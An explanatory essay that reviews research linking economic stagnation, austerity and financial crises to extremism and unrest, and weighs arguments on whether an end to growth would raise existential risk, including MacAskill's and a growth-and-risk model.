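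Since growth explains so little of the Nazi vote, researchers have looked at how the German government responded to the slump. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

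The link between austerity and Nazi support also held between neighbouring districts on either side of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets, so it is less likely to be explained by a worse slump in places with harsher austerity. Places where health spending fell more had higher mortality and moved further toward the Nazis. The unemployed mostly turned to the left. People slightly better off, who had more to lose from higher taxes and spending cuts, were more likely to vote for the Nazis, which fits loss aversion.

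Because these comparisons show only which places swung furthest, they can't establish how Hitler would have done nationally without austerity. The Nazi vote share had already jumped from under 3% to 18.3% in September 1930, only two months after Brüning's first austerity plan. It fell from 37.3% to 33.1% between July and November 1932, after a new government began to relax austerity, but by then the economy was also improving and the Allies had in effect cancelled Germany's war debts.

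Hitler needed more than votes to take power. The Nazis never won a majority, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor after their vote had fallen. Extremist voting and political violence rose together in Germany, where the Nazis had a private army of several hundred thousand men. Most far-right parties in today's democracies have no comparable force, so a rise in their vote does not imply a similar rise in violence.

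### Why financial crises are different

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected results from 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. In their far-right data, which begin in 1919, the average vote share rose from about 6% in the five years before a financial crisis to about 10% in the five years after. When they also allowed for growth and inflation, far-right parties' vote share typically rose by about 30%, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left did not gain comparably.

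Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. The same was true of recessions that involved no financial crash but were as deep as those that did, with output shrinking by an average of 5.8% a year. This is evidence against the view that lost income by itself turns people to extremists. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2015) suggests that voters excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock, but blame politicians and bankers for a crash and resent paying for the bailout. If so, the political effect of stagnation would depend on whom people hold responsible for it.

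Financial crises were also followed by more street protest, with demonstrations almost tripling, riots doubling and general strikes rising by at least a third. But the rise in far-right support and most other political effects had faded within ten years. The 2008 crisis therefore cannot easily explain the far right's success in much of Europe in 2024 and 2025, unless later shocks, such as the pandemic and the inflation that followed, prolonged its effects.

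### Budget cuts and unrest

Slow growth reduces tax revenue, so governments may have to cut spending or raise taxes. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied how both affected unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. They measured unrest by adding up demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when spending was rising, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when it cut 5% or more. Tax rises had little or no effect on unrest.

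| Growth in output | Incidents after a spending cut of 1% of GDP | Incidents after a spending cut of 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| −2% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| −10% | 0.27 | 0.89 |

The table shows the number of incidents their estimates predict each year in a country of 10 million people. Going from healthy growth to a mild recession adds about 0.1 incidents, roughly as many as a spending cut of 1.5% of GDP. The growth people could expect the next year made no measurable difference. This suggests that a stagnant country could avoid much of the unrest by raising taxes instead of cutting services, although slow growth would make it harder to avoid doing one or the other.

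A slump can cause both cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that seemed to follow the example of neighbouring countries. The estimated effect was then about ten times as large. Both methods suggest that cuts increase protests, but the estimates differ too much to be certain by how much.

Most unrest in this sense is nonviolent. Peaceful demonstrations count as much as riots, and the link with austerity comes mainly from riots, demonstrations and strikes, not from assassinations or coups. Protests also do not necessarily change election results. Ponticelli and Voth cite research by Alesina and others which found that governments typically do not lose votes after austerity. Over the long run, unrest has not followed growth. It averaged 0.7 incidents a year between 1994 and 2008, about half the average for the whole period, although western Europe was growing far more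 slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Rival explanations of recent populism

*Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements* (Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier, 2024) treats Donald Trump's presidency, the Brexit vote and the success of nationalist parties in Germany, France, Sweden and Italy as signs of one trend. Growth slowed in all these countries, but many other things changed too.

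Unequal growth fits the American case well in 2016, but less well afterwards. When Trump first won that year, median household income was barely above its 1999 level, although output per person had grown by about a fifth. Friedman's thesis predicts political trouble in such conditions. But median household income reached a record in 2019, well above its level 15 years earlier, and American politics did not become calmer.

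Losses from trade partly explain why votes shifted more in some places than in others. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that American areas facing more competition from Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Among these areas, mostly white ones moved toward conservative Republicans, while majority-minority ones moved toward liberal Democrats. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) found that western European regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more for nationalist parties. These losses came from China's rapid growth, so a worldwide slowdown might have reduced them.

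Immigration also matters, and it may interact with the economy. Matt Golder, cited by de Bromhead and colleagues, found that in western Europe from 1970 to 2000, unemployment helped right-wing populists only where there were many immigrants. Martin Halla and colleagues (2017) estimated that immigration explained only about a tenth of the regional variation in votes for Austria's Freedom Party.

Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris put more weight on culture. They argue that older and less educated voters are reacting against decades of change in attitudes to religion, sex and nationality, and that cultural attitudes predict populist voting better than economic hardship does. This comparison may understate the role of hardship, which may have shaped those attitudes years earlier. But the estimates by Chinoy and colleagues (2026) suggest that slow growth in childhood has only a small effect on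 zero-sum thinking, so it probably does not explain most of the cultural divide.

The evidence on the media is mixed. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) found that the spread of mobile internet reduced confidence in governments and, in Europe, helped populist parties. But Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarization in the United States had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. They also compared 12 rich democracies over four decades and found that hostility between supporters of different parties grew fastest in the United States and fell in six of the others, including Germany and Japan. If slow growth or the internet were enough to polarize a country, hostility should have risen in nearly all of them.

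Recent election results do not follow growth closely either. The far-right Alternative for Germany won 20.8% of the vote in February 2025, after two years of shrinking output. Three months later the Portuguese party Chega won 22.8% in an economy growing by about 2% a year. Poland elected the nationalist Law and Justice party in 2015, after its economy had grown every year for more than two decades.

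### Democracies that stagnated

A few rich democracies have had almost no growth for a decade or more. Portugal's output per person was no higher in 2013 than in 2000, and it also went through a debt crisis and severe austerity. There were huge demonstrations, but no far-right party won a seat in parliament until Chega did in 2019, after growth had returned. Chega's rise could be a delayed reaction to the stagnation, though voters had by then seen several years of rising incomes.

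By the early 2020s, Japan's economy had grown very slowly for three decades, and average real wages were lower than in 1997. The same party governed for most of that time, and the murder rate remained one of the lowest in the world. In July 2025 Sanseito, a party with the slogan "Japanese First", won 14 seats in the upper house. By then prices had been rising faster than wages for about three years and the number of foreign residents had reached a record, both much more recent changes than the slowdown in growth.

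Italy is the clearest case of stagnation in a large democracy, with output per person about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Its voters turned against the established parties. The populist Five Star Movement came first in 2018 with almost a third of the vote, and in 2022 Giorgia Meloni, whose party has roots in postwar neo-fascism, became prime minister. But murders more than halved between 2000 and 2019. Italy's period of political terrorism, in which several hundred people died, was mainly in the 1970s, when the economy was growing by more than 3% a year.

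## Whether a permanent end to growth would raise long-term risk

Portugal, Japan and Italy stagnated while most of the world kept growing, so they could still import new technology and hope to catch up. No modern society has lived through a permanent, worldwide end to growth, so arguments about it rely on models and on guesses about future technology. Many of these arguments concern an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

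### MacAskill on stagnation

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could leave humanity stuck with dangerous technology. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff, who will tire and fall if he stops but may reach safety if he keeps going. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten civilisation, and there is no reliable defence against either, though further research might provide one.

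A small yearly risk of catastrophe adds up if it never falls. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* compares staying at today's level of technology for millennia to "buying a lot of lottery tickets for world destruction".

MacAskill thinks progress could stall because new ideas are getting harder to find and the world's population will probably shrink, leaving fewer people to look for them. If women had 1.5 children on average, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller than the last. At that rate, the population would fall to 100 million in 500 years, according to Sillitto's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today*. MacAskill has put the chance of dangerous stagnation at about 35%, while the forecaster Eli Lifland puts it at 5%.

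In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill relies on growth models known to forecast poorly over long periods. The economist Charles Jones, whose work MacAskill uses, wrote in 2020 that his results were not a forecast and that artificial intelligence might keep ideas coming even with fewer people. This effect of artificial intelligence looks more likely now than it did in 2020.

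It is less clear that MacAskill expects stagnation to cause zero-sum conflict. Scott Alexander says in his Astral Codex Ten summary that when growth slows, people guard what they have and "play zero-sum games with each other", but he does not quote MacAskill on this or separate the book's view from his own. Sillitto also predicts a zero-sum pursuit of wealth, but the quoted passage from the book is about values. In it, MacAskill suggests that a stagnant world would have less economic reason to encourage scientific inquiry and would favour "hierarchy and conformity". This is closer to Thiel's deformed but quiet society than to a world at war. MacAskill's argument about extinction does not require more conflict, since a constant yearly risk is enough.

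### Why growth must eventually end

MacAskill also argues that growth cannot continue forever. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size in 10,000 years. There are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each atom would have to produce 10¹⁹ times as much as the whole world does today.

Sillitto's review gives the period as 5,000 years and adds that growth will probably stop within 100 years, but neither figure follows from this arithmetic. After 5,000 years of 2% growth, output would be about 10⁴³ times today's, far below one present-day world economy per atom. Reaching that level would take about 7,800 years at 2% growth, or 15,500 years at 1%.

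Schliesser doubts that the number of atoms limits growth at all, because people could keep getting more value from each atom. This is possible in principle, since GDP measures value, but an increase on this scale is very hard to believe.

Ecological economists expect limits much sooner. Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, cite research that humanity has crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", which mark safe levels of pressure on the climate, water and other natural systems. They doubt that economies can keep growing while using fewer resources and polluting less. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than two-thirds, so an economy can grow while cutting emissions. But emissions are only one form of environmental damage, and Britain imports many goods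 whose production pollutes other countries.

If growth has to end at some point, MacAskill's argument depends on whether the world has become safe by then. An end to growth in 2050 could leave people with nuclear weapons and no better way to control them, though it might do no harm if it came several thousand years from now.

### How faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this reasoning into a model. In its simplest version, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The total risk, X, is the sum over all levels of

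yearly risk at that level × years spent there.

The chance of surviving is then e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level without changing the yearly risk there, so it lowers X.

Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% for the next 100 years of normal progress, 0.3% for the following 100 years, and zero after that.

| Chance of surviving | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | 1,000 years |
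|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops now | 90% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| Normal growth | 90% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Progress at twice the speed | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Doubling the speed of progress makes the first century more dangerous because the world reaches the 0.3% stage sooner, but it halves the total risk. Stopping is safer than normal growth for almost 400 years, but much more dangerous after that. People who care mainly about their children and grandchildren could therefore reasonably want to slow down, while people who care about the distant future would want to speed up.

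Whether a permanent end to growth would raise long-term risk depends on whether the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. If that risk stays above some fixed level however advanced technology becomes, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and faster growth cannot make it more certain.

The model also treats an end to growth as an end to all progress in safety. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version that Aschenbrenner posted as leopold (2019), one participant suggested that work on clean energy or relations between great powers could continue without growth. That would change the result a great deal. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, X would be only about 0.1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely about 90%.

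### Wealth and the demand for safety

The simple version does not explain why advanced technology should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In their fuller model, the yearly risk is

r = kA^α x^β,

where A is the most that people could consume with current technology, x is the share of it they do consume, and k sets the overall level of risk. Giving up consumption could mean banning a dangerous process or paying to detect new diseases.

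In the paper's example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles A and people consume all of the gain, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption unchanged instead, x falls by half and the new risk is 2 × ¼, or half the old one. A richer society can therefore reduce the risk without consuming less.

Whether people want to do so enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. If γ is above 1, the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or below, catastrophe is certain in the long run. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, growth made cooperation harder when γ was above 1. If the same γ applies in both settings, growth cannot both give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely and make cooperation easier.

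Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, growth at 2% and the present yearly risk at 0.1%, a figure from a 2007 review by the economist Nicholas Stern. With these values, the yearly risk rises for about 25 more years before it starts to fall, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If growth fell permanently from 2% to 1%, the chance of survival would be 42% at most, because the world would spend twice as long at each level of technology and have a less valuable future to protect. If growth stopped altogether, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

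These results assume that the world makes enormous sacrifices for safety. With the same numbers, within a century of starting to pay for safety, the world gives up at least 70% of what it could consume. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters, but actual spending is still far below 70%.

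### When new discoveries are the danger

Faster growth is less clearly helpful if the main danger comes from making new discoveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation. In this analogy, faster growth brings the same inventions sooner, while stopping prevents all those not yet made, including any that would destroy civilisation.

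Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by multiplying the yearly risk by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly risk is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the world spends half as long at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel. If ζ is 2, the total risk doubles, and if ζ is 0.5, it falls by about 30%.

Safety policy can make speed less dangerous in this version too. A programme that tests sewage for new diseases can reduce the risk from many experiments at once, so it protects more people per year when there are more experiments. Safety equipment lacks this advantage if every laboratory must buy its own.

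In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed can have a limit if risk rises more than proportionally with experimentation. But it is still above zero if existing technology poses any risk.

How much stopping growth would help also depends on the period. In the discussion of the 2019 version, Trammell guessed that halting growth might reduce the present risk from 1% a century to 0.8%, because most of that risk comes from sources such as existing nuclear stockpiles. Another participant started from Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of human-caused catastrophe over the next 100 years, and thought that stopping now might reduce it to between 0.3% and 4% by preventing dangers such as uncontrolled artificial intelligence.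 The two estimates are compatible, since Ord's figure mostly reflects technology that he expects later in the century. But even a risk of 0.8% a century would add up to a 55% chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that standard economic models support prioritizing safety over faster growth as countries get richer. In one of Jones's models, growth and safety compete for inventors, though growth itself is harmless. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging work on dangerous pathogens could reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

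### What conflict would change

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies existential risk, objects that the original model assumes the whole world sets safety policy together, which he calls "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a world would have no nuclear arsenals, because it would spend nothing on fighting itself. Real governments may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens are.

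Suppose a safety measure costs 5 and is worth 2 to each of ten countries. Together they would pay for it, because it is worth 20 to them in total, but none would pay for it alone. Growth could eventually raise its value to each country above 5, which would give one of them reason to act alone. But richer countries also have more to lose from conquest, so they may spend more on dangerous weapons.

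Conflict therefore weakens the case that growth leads to safety, because that case requires the yearly risk of catastrophe to keep falling towards zero. If military rivalry kept the risk from falling below 0.02%, a growing world would also suffer a catastrophe eventually, after another 5,000 years on average.

In a stagnant world, conflict mainly changes how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose civilisation faces a constant 0.1% yearly risk of ending for good, and half of that risk comes from war. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 37%. The chance falls to 29% if stagnation makes war 50% more likely, and rises to 47% if the end of power shifts makes war half as likely. These calculations count only wars that would end civilisation for good, which are much rarer than wars between great powers. According to Reason, MacAskill thinks the survivors could recover fairly quickly even from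 a nuclear war that killed 99% of people.

### Cowen's case for growth

Tyler Cowen makes a broader case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay about the book, he says that societies should hold firmly only to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He argues that a much richer society is better for virtually everyone, and that people's wellbeing should not count for less just because they live in the future. His measure of wealth includes leisure and the state of the environment, so he does not favour every policy that raises GDP.

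Cowen's main evidence is the effect of compound growth. He writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, its living standards in 1990 would have been no higher than Mexico's. If a country grows two percentage points faster each year, after about 55 years it is three times as rich as it would otherwise have been.

These figures show how much people would miss out on without growth, but not that people would fight over it. Cowen suggests that richer societies have kinder and more tolerant workplaces, but this could be an effect of how rich they are and so could last after growth ended. He concedes that his argument would fail if progress always reversed itself in the long run. The argument is also much stronger against stagnation than against a slowdown. Joshua Kim, a sociologist who replied to the essay, noted that growth of just under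 2% would still raise American output per person from about $60,000 to $90,000 by 2050, and asked why faster growth should then matter more than fairer sharing.

### Living without growth

Critics of growth reply that growth created many of the dangers MacAskill wants it to solve. Countries with richer, more advanced economies built the first nuclear weapons, and burning fossil fuels is changing the climate. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of MacAskill's book, also rejects using the word "stagnation" for every society without growth. It describes a steady economy as a "dynamic equilibrium", in which much can change without the economy expanding. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in 1848, when he wrote that people could keep improving their lives after capital and population stopped growing.

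Post-growth economists such as Tim Jackson and Jason Hickel argue that rich countries could provide a good life without further growth by sharing income and work more evenly and guaranteeing basic services. If people felt secure, they would have less reason to see their neighbours' success as a threat. This change would be difficult, because sharing more evenly would impose the kind of loss that Thurow expected organised groups to block. But people might come to accept the new shares once the change was complete.

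Terry-Doyle and Barrett tested whether an economy without growth could avoid financial collapse. They built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many households, firms and banks each follow their own rules. Productivity grew by an average of 2% a year in some runs and not at all in others.

| | Without productivity growth, compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|
| Total output | Less volatile |
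| Unemployment | Lower |
| Workers' share of output | Higher |
| Corporate debt relative to output | Lower |
| Inflation | Higher |
| Economic crises | More frequent and more severe |
| Bankruptcy risk during crises | Higher |
| Concentration of business in large firms | Greater |

Debt is lower partly because firms in the model want to borrow more when their productivity and profits rise. The political effects could be good or bad. Lower unemployment and a larger share for workers should reduce resentment, but historically, financial crises helped the far right more than ordinary recessions did.

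Terry-Doyle and Barrett left government out of the model because public spending would smooth the ups and downs they wanted to study. The model therefore has no welfare payments, taxes or armies, and it also has no foreign countries. An economy could also work without growth in several earlier models, though not in one by Mathias Binswanger. These results are evidence that capitalism might survive zero growth, but not that rival states would stay at peace.

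### When only one country stops growing

Post-growth writers have written much less about military rivalry than about work, debt and the environment. The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, an American organisation, argues that growth itself threatens international stability. This argument is plausible if growing countries compete for scarce resources, but it does not explain how a country that stopped growing could protect itself from one that kept growing.

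Suppose two equal economies each spend 2% of output on their armed forces, and only one keeps growing, at 2% a year. To match its rival's spending, the stagnant country would need to spend 4% of its output after 35 years, 8% after 70 and 16% after 105. The extra spending would take money from the public services that are supposed to keep its citizens content. If its leaders foresaw this, they would also have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

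The country might not need to match its rival, because it could join an alliance or rely on nuclear weapons, which can deter a much richer enemy. South Korea's economy is more than 50 times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. But relying on nuclear weapons would prolong the risk that MacAskill fears.

If all the great powers stopped growing together, none would fall behind, much as in Beckley's forecast of a world without rising powers. But an agreement to stop would be hard to enforce, because growth of 0.3% a year is within the range of ordinary revisions to GDP figures. A government that secretly allowed that much growth would have an economy 16% larger after 50 years.
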